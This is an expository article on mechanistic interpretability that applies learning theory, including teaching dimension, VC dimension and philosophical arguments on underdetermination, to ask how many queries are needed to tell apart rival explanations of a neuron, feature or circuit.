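# How many queries it takes to tell apart explanations of a neural network component

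## Components, explanations and queries

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does by examining its internal parts. Researchers pick a part, test it on some inputs and propose a description of what it does. They might propose that one unit responds to legal clauses, or that a group of units works out who received the gift in a sentence. The possible inputs usually far outnumber the tests, so several descriptions that contradict one another can fit every result. Learning theory, the mathematical study of how much evidence it takes to identify an unknown rule, has answers to questions such as how many tests, and which ones, would rule out all but one description. Applying those answers to neural networks requires exact definitions of the parts, the descriptions and the tests.

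### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which calculates a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. Most language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has an attention sublayer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward sublayer, or MLP, which works on each position separately.

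A neuron is one unit in the middle of the feed-forward sublayer. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to produce a single number, its activation. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as firing when its activation is positive. This is a simplification for newer models, in which strongly negative activations can also be important.

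An attention head is one of several units that run in parallel in the attention sublayer. Each head carries information from some positions in the text to others. Some heads link neighbouring words, some follow grammatical dependencies and some concentrate on rare words.

Features have a less settled definition. Many neurons activate on several seemingly unrelated kinds of input, a property called polysemanticity, so some researchers look for meaning in patterns spread over many neurons. A feature in this sense is usually a direction in the space of activations. The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations by combining a few features from a large dictionary. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that autoencoders from separate training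 runs can yield different individual features for the same network.

In 2026 some researchers went back to studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a breakdown of a model's computation as autoencoder features do. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treats positive and negative activations as separate cases and estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The estimate depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. The choice between neurons and features matters less for counting tests than it might seem, because both are functions that take an input and return a number.

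A circuit is a larger object. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, treat the network as a graph of neurons and connections, and define a circuit as a part of that graph containing at least one path from the inputs to the outputs. In practice, researchers use the word for a part they believe carries out some behaviour. A well-known example in the small language model GPT-2 is a set of attention heads that picks out the indirect object of a sentence. "Component" here means whatever is under study, whether a neuron, a feature, a head or a group of these.

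### How a neuron gets its description

Researchers usually find out what a neuron responds to by running a large body of text through the network and recording the neuron's activation at every token (a word or piece of a word). They then pull out the passages where the activation was highest and look for what those passages have in common. In 2023 a team at OpenAI used another language model, GPT-4, for this last step and had it write descriptions for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Many later studies have used the same method.

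*ADAG* (2026), a system that automatically labels parts of language models, gives the describing model text excerpts with the activating tokens marked and instructs it to identify which features of the text make the neuron activate strongly. The prompt also states that an activation can depend only on words that came earlier. A companion prompt, for describing which next words a neuron promotes, calls for as few words as possible. This works as a rule for choosing among descriptions that fit the excerpts equally well, but the excerpts give no evidence that the shortest one is right.

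Researchers then score the description. In the OpenAI method, a second model sees the description and a text sample, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Only about 1,000 of the GPT-2 XL neurons scored 0.8 or more. Feldhus and Kopf say that even a high score is hard to interpret, since it may reflect the predicting model's skill at guessing patterns.

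Descriptions have since improved a good deal. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents that run experiments on a neuron before describing it. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, however, because random text seldom contains the near misses on which two good descriptions would disagree.

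A neuron can show a convincing pattern in one text collection and a different one in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early transformer. The Quora questions that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences reported events and opened with a date, and those from novels described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. Across four text collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron, and they found patterns about as often for random directions as for neurons. Each pattern was real in its own collection, so checking only one collection would have given an incomplete explanation.

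### An example with ten features

An explanation is a claim about which function a component computes, meaning what it outputs for every input. Some explanations also cover the steps in between. The explanation class is the set of explanations that a researcher considers possible before testing. A query is one experiment and its answer, which in the simplest case are a chosen input and the resulting output. The surviving set consists of the explanations in the class that agree with every answer so far. Each query either shrinks the surviving set or leaves it unchanged.

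Take a component that reads ten features, numbered 1 to 10, each of them on or off. The component either fires or stays silent. There are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible inputs. A researcher has tested some of them and proposes that the component fires exactly when features 2, 5 and 7 are on, whatever the other seven are doing. Suppose that this is true. The researcher does not know it yet, and has at least these rivals to worry about:

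| Rival explanation: the component fires when these are on | Where it differs from "2, 5 and 7" | Number of such inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 on, 7 off | 128 |
| 2, 5, 7 and 9 | 2, 5 and 7 on, 9 off | 64 |
| 2, 5 and 7, except on one particular input | that one input | 1 |

One query is enough to separate "2 and 5" from "2, 5 and 7". The query switches on features 2 and 5 and leaves the other eight off. The component should fire if "2 and 5" is right and stay silent if "2, 5 and 7" is right. It stays silent, which removes "2 and 5" from the surviving set. The other two rivals are also consistent with silence, so they remain.

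A badly chosen query can give no information. Switching on all ten features makes the component fire, as "2 and 5", "2, 5 and 7" and "2, 5, 7 and 9" all predict. No input on which this component fires can refute "2 and 5", because features 2 and 5 are on in every such input. A researcher who collects only the strongest activations, as in the usual method of describing neurons, could therefore collect them indefinitely without ruling it out.

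How much work remains also depends on the explanation class. If the researcher allows only rules of the form "fires when all of these features are on", the class has 1,024 members, one for each set of features, and it excludes the rival with a single exception. If the researcher allows every possible rule for ten on/off features, the class has 2<sup>1024</sup> members, a number with 309 digits, and each rule has others that differ from it on just one input. The choice of class therefore determines how large a teaching set must be, where a teaching set is a set of inputs whose answers rule out every explanation but one.

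The example is tidier than real components, but Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied something close to it in an image classifier. They counted a neuron as on wherever its activation was in the top 0.5%, and used 1,105 human-labelled concepts, such as "water" or "blue", each on or off at every pixel. Their explanations were formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, for instance "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Expanding the explanation class from single concepts to formulas of up to ten concepts changed the best explanation of one neuron, unit 106, from "bullring" to sports fields in general, except football fields.

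Classes like this grow quickly. A formula given by La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, puts the number of admissible formulas with at most *n* concepts at

Σ<sub>k=1..n</sub> c<sup>k−1</sup> · K(K−1)···(K−k+1),

where *K* is the number of concepts and *c* the number of ways to join two of them. For 1,105 concepts, three ways of joining (AND, OR, AND NOT) and at most three concepts per formula, that comes to about 12 billion, counting "A and B" separately from "B and A". Mu and Andreas therefore searched step by step, keeping only the ten best partial formulas each time. La Rosa and Gilpin devised a search that is sure to find the best formula, and showed that 10–40% of explanations from the step-by-step method had not been the best in their class when concepts overlapped.

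Even the best formula may fit a neuron only loosely. The ten-concept formula for unit 106 scored 0.17 on a scale where 1 means the formula and the neuron are on at exactly the same pixels. Requiring an explanation to agree with every answer is a demanding idealisation. Plain English descriptions raise a further difficulty, because nobody writes down the class of all short English phrases before testing.

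Real features are also hard to vary one at a time. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example that if sentiment and topic always change together in the available texts, no test on those texts can show which of them matters. Researchers can sometimes avoid this problem by making their own inputs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes an automated agent that generates new images or edits existing ones to work out what a neuron in a vision model responds to.

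### The same function by different steps

Explanations of the second kind describe the internal steps by which a component computes its function. The ten-feature component might first check whether features 2 and 5 are both on, and then combine the result with 7. It might instead check 5 and 7 first and then combine the result with 2, or count how many of the three are on and fire when the count reaches three. These mechanisms give the same output on all 1,024 inputs, so someone who sees only inputs and outputs can't tell which one the component uses, even after testing every input.

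Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, compare explaining a neural network to cognitive science, where researchers can observe behaviour and brain chemistry but want to know the algorithm that lies between them. They warn of "just-so" stories, plausible algorithms unrelated to a model's internal workings. Their theory, causal abstraction, sets conditions under which a simple algorithm is a faithful simplification of a network.

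Méloux and colleagues split explanations of this kind into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the place in the network that carries it out. They call two explanations incompatible when both address the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or the place. The simplification must be the same because many differences between explanations are harmless. For example, "it adds the numbers" is compatible with "it adds the numbers digit by digit, carrying the ones". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that one circuit can have several interpretations at different levels of detail, and that the circuit itself always counts as an interpretation, though a useless one.

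A component's effect on the rest of the network is a separate question from when it activates. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that adds the word "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. The neuron's activation and its effect are two different functions, and a query about the first need not reveal anything about the second.

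### Kinds of access

Joshi and colleagues illustrate the role of access with two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. No amount of looking at them, weighing them or picking them up will tell them apart, but a magnet will do so at once. For neural networks, the kinds of access are as follows, roughly from weaker to stronger.

1. Outputs only, or black-box access. The researcher chooses an input and sees what the component does. How many inputs, and which, leave one function in the surviving set?
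2. Gradients. Besides the output, the researcher learns how fast it would change if each input number moved slightly. This requires graded inputs and outputs, since an on/off switch has no slope. How many points does the researcher need when each answer holds so much more, and where should they lie?
3. Setting internal values. The researcher fixes some numbers inside the network and watches the output. A query now consists of an input, a choice of internal parts and the values to give them. How many such experiments does it take, and which ones, to separate mechanisms that agree on every input?
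4. Reading internal values and weights. The researcher can see every number in the network. Which of them have to be read, and how much calculation does it take to get from them to an explanation?

"Outputs" here means the outputs of the component under study. To see whether a neuron fires, a researcher must take a reading from inside the network, but if that is the only internal reading, access to the neuron itself is black-box. External auditors, who examine whole AI systems, classify access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) places neuron activations under "grey-box" access, which covers many degrees of partial insight into a system. It places gradients under white-box access, or under a close substitute that lets auditors run any analysis without copying the weights.

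When a query changes a network's internal values, the result can depend on which replacement values are used. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, lists four ways to set a neuron: to zero, to its average, to its value on some other prompt, or to its value on a prompt chosen for the purpose, which is known as patching. In one experiment, a small language model answered questions about capital cities while Yavuz overwrote 12 of its neurons. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%, but giving them their values from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question, so someone who tried only zeros might have wrongly concluded that these neurons hold the answer.

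Anyone with full access to a network's weights can compute what it does on any input, and Geiger and colleagues grant that in this sense researchers already know all the low-level facts about it. Researchers still lack a description short enough to understand, and some assurance that it is true of inputs nobody has tried.

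## Three ways in which evidence leaves an explanation open

Two explanations can pass all the same tests for any of three reasons. The component that fires when features 2, 5 and 7 are on gives an example of each.

1. They disagree about an input that nobody has tried. "2, 5 and 7" and "2, 5, 7 and 9" both fit the results until someone switches on 2, 5 and 7 and leaves 9 off.
2. They agree about every input but disagree about something that the permitted queries can't reach. The order in which the component combines features 2, 5 and 7 is one example.
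3. They differ only in how they name the component's states. "On when all three features are present" and "off when any of the three is absent" describe the same behaviour, so no experiment could favour either.

More tests of the same kind will separate rival explanations that predict different outputs for some input. Separating explanations that differ in their hidden steps requires a new kind of test. No experiment can separate explanations that differ only in the names they use, but people still argue about them because a name like "AND" or "snake detector" looks like a discovery.

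### Rivals that differ on an untried input

The argument that finite testing leaves an explanation open has four premises.

1. The component computes some on/off function of *n* on/off features.
2. Before testing, every such function is possible.
3. Each query reveals, without error, what the component does on one input, and reveals nothing else.
4. The researcher has tried *m* different inputs, fewer than the 2<sup>n</sup> that exist.

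An on/off function is a table with 2<sup>n</sup> rows, each set to "on" or "off", so there are 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup></sup> functions to begin with. The *m* answers fill in *m* rows and leave the other 2<sup>n</sup> − *m* free, so 2<sup>2<sup>n</sup> − m</sup> functions remain in the surviving set.

With five features there are 32 inputs and 4,294,967,296 possible functions. Twenty queries leave 12 inputs untested, so 4,096 functions still fit the answers. Even 31 queries leave two. Any twenty different inputs leave the same number of functions, so careful selection doesn't help. On each untested input, exactly half of the remaining functions have the component firing, so under these premises the twenty answers give no information about what it will do there.

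Trying every input is feasible when there are five features, but not when there are many more. The 1,105 visual concepts that Mu and Andreas used have 2<sup>1105</sup> combinations, a number with 333 digits, although most of those combinations could never occur in a picture.

The problem is worse when the component returns a number instead of on or off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes the standard result that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. If *f* fits the answers at inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>m</sub>, then so does *f*(*x*) + *c*(*x* − *x*<sub>1</sub>)(*x* − *x*<sub>2</sub>)···(*x* − *x*<sub>m</sub>) for every number *c*, because the added part is zero at each tested point. A new data point rules out infinitely many curves but still leaves infinitely many others. The entry cautions that scientists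 seldom test fundamental theories by fitting curves, so the result implies nothing directly about most of science. That caution applies less here because a component does compute a function.

Saul Kripke gave the best-known example of such a rival in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He defined an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has never added a number as large as 57, all of their past sums fit "plus" and "quus" equally well. For 68 and 57, however, plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Seeing the person answer 125 to that one additional sum would rule out quus, but not a version with a threshold above 68.

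Kripke asked what makes it true that the person meant addition all along, not just what evidence there is for it. He objected to the natural answer, that the person would have said 125 if asked, because people can respond only to numbers short enough to take in, and they make mistakes. Someone who answers 5 might be applying quus correctly or adding badly. Similarly, a calculating machine's gears can slip, so its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it has broken down or is correctly running an odd program.

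Edward Moore proved a theorem about machines with memory in "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956). These machines have finitely many internal states, and at each step the current state and an input symbol determine the next state. The experimenter sees only the outputs, but may run several copies of the machine from the same starting state. Moore showed that for any machine and any finite experiment of this kind, there are other machines that would have produced the same results, each of which some further experiment would distinguish from the original.

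If an experiment feeds no copy of the machine more than *k* symbols, a rival machine can imitate the original while counting its steps, then give different outputs once the count passes *k*. The two machines give the same outputs throughout the experiment, so Moore concluded that no experiment can identify a completely unknown machine among all finite-state machines. The counter requires extra states, however, so the argument fails if the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states.

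### Whether every function is possible

Both the counting argument and Moore's theorem depend on allowing a very large class of explanations. Background knowledge can make that class much smaller. Suppose a researcher knows that a component adds up weighted inputs from five on/off features and fires when the total passes a threshold. Only 94,572 of the 4.29 billion on/off functions of five features have this form.

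The answers can also determine what the component does on untried inputs. Suppose it is silent with every feature off, fires with only feature 1 on, and fires with only feature 2 on. The first result means that the threshold is not below zero. The other two mean that each feature's weight exceeds the threshold by itself. Since the threshold is not negative, the sum of the two weights exceeds it too. The component will therefore fire with both features on, so that input does not need to be tested.

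Restricting explanations to a class saves queries, but the result is reliable only if the researcher knows that the class contains the true function. If it doesn't, the researcher can rule out every explanation in the class but one, and the one that remains will still be false. For example, a neuron deep in a language model applies a simple rule to numbers from earlier layers, but those layers have already transformed the text extensively, so the neuron may be nothing like a weighted sum as a function of the text.

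Philosophers of science have made a different reply. They accept the number of surviving explanations but deny that all of them are equally credible. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, distinguishes data-equivalent theories, which fit the evidence collected so far, from empirically equivalent theories, which share every observable consequence. Worrall grants the physicist Pierre Duhem's point that anyone can produce a data-equivalent rival to an accepted theory, but sees no reason to think the evidence supports the rival equally well.

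Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that fitting the evidence is different from being supported by it. Singh (2022) sets out the argument with their examples in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*. The theory of continental drift implies that climates have changed all over the Earth, and also that magnetic rocks of different ages point in different directions. Measurements of the rocks support the theory and, through it, the claim about climate, even though that claim doesn't predict anything about magnetism. Their other example is the hypothesis that reading scripture brings on puberty in boys. If a thousand boys read scripture from the age of seven and all have reached puberty by sixteen, the result is what the hypothesis predicts but isn't evidence for it.

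The same could hold for a network. If researchers had exhaustively tested hundreds of similar components and found that all of them responded to plain combinations of features, that would support "2, 5 and 7" over "2, 5 and 7, except on one particular input", even if both fitted every test of this component. Such support requires a well-tested general theory, as the theory of drift was for ancient climates. Without one, Laudan and Leplin's point implies that the explanations that fit every test may differ in credibility, but it doesn't provide a way to rank them.

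John Earman, whose objection the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, held that nobody can tell how serious the problem is without first choosing a method of inference. He favoured the Bayesian method, which gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence comes in. The five-feature case supports his view. If all 4,294,967,296 functions start with equal probability, then after twenty answers the chance that the component fires on the next untried input is still exactly one half. A researcher can learn about untried inputs only by giving some functions more weight than others from the start. People usually assume that simple functions are more likely.

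Many philosophers would also want to see a serious rival to an explanation before worrying that the evidence leaves it open. Some recipes generate a rival to any theory, such as André Kukla's proposal that the world obeys the theory when someone is observing and does something else the rest of the time. Kyle Stanford argues that such rivals pose no special problem for science because they are versions of Descartes' all-powerful deceiver, who could fake all our experience. That seems fair in physics, but in a neural network, a function that follows a rule on the tested inputs and does something else on others is ordinary. A network that has memorised its training examples may compute such a function, and a person who trains a hidden trigger into a network creates one on purpose.

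The premise that answers come without error is also open to some doubt. Duhem pointed out that scientists always test a hypothesis together with assumptions about instruments and circumstances, so a failed prediction shows only that something in the group is wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory and posited another planet, Neptune, which they found in 1846. They also posited a planet called Vulcan to explain why Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but Vulcan doesn't exist.

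The correct label for a text can be in doubt, unlike the settings of ten numbered switches. If a neuron that supposedly detects sarcasm does not activate on a passage labelled sarcastic, the explanation may be wrong, or the person who labelled the passage may have misread it. A researcher can therefore keep almost any explanation by relabelling enough of the passages that conflict with it.

### Rivals that need another kind of query

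Worrall's second relation, empirical equivalence, corresponds to agreement on every input. In the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's standard example, Newton's physics gives the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant speed in some direction, so no observation made inside the universe could distinguish the two.

Laudan and Leplin replied that such verdicts are provisional. What counts as observable changes with new instruments, and theories yield predictions only with the help of further assumptions, which also change. Evidence may therefore later distinguish two theories that nobody can tell apart today. Defenders of underdetermination answer that the difficulty remains, because at any given time a theory may have some rival that nobody can yet tell apart from it, even if it isn't always the same rival.

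Both sides can be more exact about a neural network because the possible instruments are known in advance. They can specify whether "equivalent" means equivalent for someone who sees only outputs or for someone who can also set internal values. Unlike a physicist, a researcher who can read every weight and activation has no better instrument to wait for. Even then, several accounts of a trained network's internal steps can fit the evidence, but the dispute is about how to describe numbers that everyone can see.

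### Rivals that differ only in names

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Both inputs and the output carry either a low voltage (0.2–0.7 volts) or a high one (1.0–1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. Which logical function the gate computes depends on which voltage we choose to stand for 1 ("true") and which for 0 ("false").

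| Input voltages | Output voltage | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The third column is the table for AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the fourth is the table for OR, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 0. Both columns describe the same voltages, and there are no queries left to make.

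A few functions are unchanged by the swap, including NOT and "at least two of these three are on". Fresco and colleagues show that such functions get rarer as inputs are added. They make up one in 2<sup>2<sup>n−1</sup></sup> of the on/off functions of *n* inputs, which is a quarter for two inputs and one in 65,536 for five.

One response is that the competing explanations are really the same explanation, stated in different ways. *The Identical Rivals Response to Underdetermination* (Frost-Arnold and Magnus, 2010) examines this response in general. A theory in French and its German translation aren't rivals, and neither are a theory in metric units and the same theory in imperial ones. Einstein reasoned in the same way about a more substantial case. The physics of his time explained the electric current differently depending on whether a magnet moved past a conductor or the conductor moved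 past the magnet, though the current was the same. Einstein took these to be two descriptions of one situation.

To treat the two descriptions as equivalent, Einstein had to give up absolute motion. Frost-Arnold and Magnus argue that, outside trivial cases, such a step always requires giving up something of this kind. It can also turn out to be a mistake. If physicists came to accept David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics, which requires absolute velocity, the two descriptions would differ after all.

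"AND, with high voltage as true" and "OR, with low voltage as true" are the same claim about the gate's voltages. They seem to conflict only when someone leaves out which voltage counts as true. Accepting both means giving up only the idea that a voltage is true or false in itself. Fresco and colleagues, however, think a scientist who settles for "AND or OR" has stopped too early, because the gate's surroundings may give a reason to prefer one.

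Names can also differ in which states they group together. Fresco and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Oron Shagrir, in which a gate has three voltage levels. The output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and medium otherwise. The gate computes OR if medium counts as high, and AND if medium counts as low.

Deciding when a neuron "fires" is a choice of this sort. Take a neuron that outputs 0 when neither of two features is present, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are. It computes OR if any positive activation counts as firing, and AND if only the strongest activations count, as in Mu and Andreas's work, which uses the top 0.5%. Reporting all three outputs would settle the disagreement, but most descriptions of neurons leave them out.

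### What a response is for

*Do retinal neurons also represent somatosensory inputs?* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2023) discusses the same problem in neuroscience. Pressing on a closed eye makes a person see light, presumably because the pressure activates cells in the retina. One could propose that these cells represent both light and touch. If we judge hypotheses by how well they predict the cells' activity, this one is better than "they represent light", which doesn't predict the response to pressure. Neuroscientists nevertheless find it absurd. The eye evolved for seeing, so they treat the response to pressure as a side effect.

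A neuron in the visual cortex responds to long, rope-like shapes. One scientist thinks it detects snakes and sometimes responds to garden hoses by mistake, while another thinks it detects long objects and makes no mistakes. They can agree about every response the neuron would ever give and still disagree about which responses are errors, so Kripke's question about the person who answers 5 applies here too. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein conclude that no amount of neuronal data could settle the matter by itself.

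The conclusion is narrow, because the two scientists agree about which function the neuron computes, and experiments can test that. But descriptions of neurons in language models often go beyond the function. For example, if a neuron described as responding to legal clauses also fires on some recipes, calling those responses mistakes is a claim about what the neuron is for.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein think that agreement about the neuron's purpose would settle such disputes, and they suggest studying evolutionary history to find that purpose. The nearest counterpart to evolutionary history for an artificial network is its training. Researchers could check whether firing on recipes improves the model's predictions on its training text or is just harmless.

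Several philosophers fix the labels of a gate in a similar way, by looking at what the rest of the system does with its output. Frances Egan's *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* recounts Shagrir's example of a system that connects two sensors to an arm. People would call the system an OR gate if the arm moves whenever at least one sensor is active, and an AND gate if it moves only when both are. Shagrir holds that the choice of labels sometimes has to depend on what the states represent. In *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*, Fresco, Artiga and Wolf appeal instead, where necessary, to the function that a state serves in the wider system.

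One example is a locust neuron that fires when an object is on a collision course with the insect, usually triggering an escape. Fresco and colleagues focus on the place where the neuron's two main signals meet, one for the object's size in the visual field and one for its speed. The signals physically add there, but adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so the same spot could count as an adder or a multiplier. Fabrizio Gabbiani's group found that the neuron's branches compress the incoming signals roughly logarithmically, and that a later stage roughly reverses the compression. The neuron as a whole therefore multiplies, and the researchers found that sums of the two signals could not fit its firing rates. Given the stages before and after the meeting point, "multiplier" is the better name for it too, although Fresco and colleagues add that the same spot might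 serve as an adder in some other mechanism.

However, the neighbouring components need labels too. If the labels 1 and 0 are swapped throughout a large circuit, every AND becomes an OR, and the description of the whole circuit remains consistent. Fresco and colleagues acknowledge that looking at the wider system may then give only a relative answer, such as that one part computes AND if another part computes a particular function. This is less of a problem for a language model than for most circuits, because its inputs and outputs are words, whose meanings can't be swapped at will.

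Even fixing a component's inputs and outputs doesn't always determine the computation between them. *Paper Spotlight*, a 2025 blog post about the work of Méloux and colleagues, describes a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two of its hidden neurons, *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub>, copy the inputs. A third, *h*<sub>3</sub>, is 1 when both inputs are 1. The output neuron is 1 when *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> − 2*h*<sub>3</sub> is more than ½.

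That sum equals (*h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>3</sub>) + (*h*<sub>2</sub> − *h*<sub>3</sub>), whose two parts mean "only the first" and "only the second". The output neuron fires when either part is 1, which makes it an OR gate. But the condition for firing can also be written as (1 − *h*<sub>3</sub>) + (*h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> − *h*<sub>3</sub>) > 1½. These parts mean "not both" and "at least one", and the neuron fires only when both are 1, which makes it an AND gate. Both descriptions fit all the weights and all four inputs. To choose between them, a researcher would need some reason to treat one pair of intermediate signals as the real one.

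## Confirming a known explanation: teaching dimension

The number of queries needed to separate one explanation from all its rivals depends on what the researcher knows at the start. A researcher needs the fewest queries when they already have the right explanation and want the shortest test that rules out every other explanation in the class. Anyone who agrees that the right explanation is in the class could then run the test and would have to accept that explanation.

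Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, framed this as a problem for a teacher. The teacher knows a rule and shows a student a series of inputs, each with its correct answer. The student knows which class the rule belongs to and may settle on any rule in the class that fits the answers. To be sure of success, the teacher has to show a teaching set, which leaves only one rule standing. Write TD(*f*, *C*) for the size of the smallest teaching set for explanation *f* in class *C*. The teaching dimension of the class is this number for the explanation that is hardest to confirm:

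TD(*C*) = max<sub>*f* in *C*</sub> TD(*f*, *C*).

Shinohara and Miyano arrived at much the same notion independently. Some mathematicians call TD(*f*, *C*) the specification number of *f*.

The teacher can use a different test for each explanation. A researcher who doesn't yet know the explanation can't do that, so finding it takes at least TD(*C*) queries in the worst case and often many more. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (2026) reports that even a measure closely related to teaching dimension underestimates how many queries this takes.

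### Four queries for a three-feature rule

If the class contains only the 1,024 plain conjunctions (rules of the form "fires when all of these features are on"), four queries can confirm that a component fires exactly when features 2, 5 and 7 are on.

| Features switched on | Answer | Rivals that this excludes | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 7 | fires | all 1,016 rules that require some other feature | 8 |
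| 5 and 7 | silent | the 4 remaining rules that don't require feature 2 | 4 |
| 2 and 7 | silent | the 2 remaining rules that don't require feature 5 | 2 |
| 2 and 5 | silent | the 1 remaining rule that doesn't require feature 7 | 1 |

Three queries would not be enough. The rival explanation "all ten features" differs from the true rule only on inputs where the component fires, so the test must include at least one of those. The rival "5 and 7" differs only when 5 and 7 are on and 2 is off, "2 and 7" only when 2 and 7 are on and 5 is off, and "2 and 5" only when 2 and 5 are on and 7 is off. The component does not fire under any of these last three conditions, and no input meets two of them, so the test also needs three non-firing inputs.

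Goldman and Kearns proved that a conjunction of *r* features, out of *n* in all, takes min(*r* + 1, *n*) queries to confirm. The minimum is there for the rule that requires all *n* features, which has no other features to exclude and so doesn't need the firing input. With ten features, the teaching dimension of the class is 10, the number of queries needed to confirm a rule that requires nine or ten features.

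Three of the four queries in the table are one feature short of making the component fire. A collection of the strongest activations never includes such inputs.

If rules may also require a feature to be off, the formula becomes min(*r* + 2, *n* + 1), so confirming "2, 5 and 7" takes five queries. The extra query switches on all ten features. Without it, "2, 5 and 7 on, and 9 off" would still fit the answers, because feature 9 was off in the first firing input.

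Some quite different classes need about as few queries. Suppose a component reads *d* measurements, each on a scale with many levels, and fires when every measurement lies within its own range. The firing inputs form a box, and 2 + 2*d* queries confirm it, two at opposite corners and one just outside each of the 2*d* faces. Three measurements take at most eight queries, however many levels each scale has.

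Another such class consists of rules of the form "fires when an odd number of these features are on". Goldman and Kearns showed that if the exclusive-or of any two rules in a class is also in the class, each well-chosen query removes at least half of the remaining rivals. The odd-number rules have this property, so ten queries are enough to confirm any of the 1,024 rules on ten features.

### Rivals with a single exception

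If we add to the plain conjunctions 1,024 rivals of the form "2, 5 and 7, except on one particular input", one for each input, the class doubles in size. Only a query on its exceptional input can exclude a rival of this kind, so confirming "2, 5 and 7" now takes all 1,024 possible queries instead of four.

Goldman and Kearns isolated this effect in a class that contains only one plain rule and its single-exception variants. With ten features, the class has 1,025 explanations and a teaching dimension of 1,024, or |*C*| − 1, where |*C*| is the number of explanations in the class. No class can have a teaching dimension above |*C*| − 1, because one query is always enough to rule out each rival.

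The class is about as simple as a class can be by another standard measure, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the members of a class produce every possible pattern of answers, and it largely determines how many random examples a learner needs to find an approximately correct rule. The VC dimension of this class is 1. On a single input, some member fires and another doesn't. On two inputs, one of the four patterns requires a rule that differs from the plain one on both, and the class has no such rule.

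The teaching dimension can also be smaller than the VC dimension. Goldman and Kearns described a class in which each explanation has its own input, and fires on that input but not on any other explanation's. Its outputs on a few further inputs give its number in binary. One query on an explanation's own input confirms it, so the teaching dimension is 1, but with 1,024 explanations the VC dimension is 10.

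They also proved that a very high teaching dimension is always due to a single explanation. If TD(*C*) is at least |*C*| − *k*, removing that explanation lowers the teaching dimension to *k* or less. The proof is short when *k* is 1. If the shortest test for an explanation *f* has as many queries as there are rivals, each query must exclude exactly one rival. On the query that excludes a rival *g*, all the other rivals agree with *f* and so disagree with *g*. Once *f* is removed, that one query is enough to confirm *g*.

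With the plain rule removed from the single-exception class, each of the 1,024 remaining variants takes one query to confirm, at its exception. Almost all the queries are therefore needed to confirm the plain rule, which is the explanation a researcher would most like to establish.

### Threshold neurons

The same problem affects the class of all neurons that add up weighted on/off inputs and fire when the total exceeds a threshold. This class is far more natural than the single-exception class, which nobody would seriously propose for a real component.

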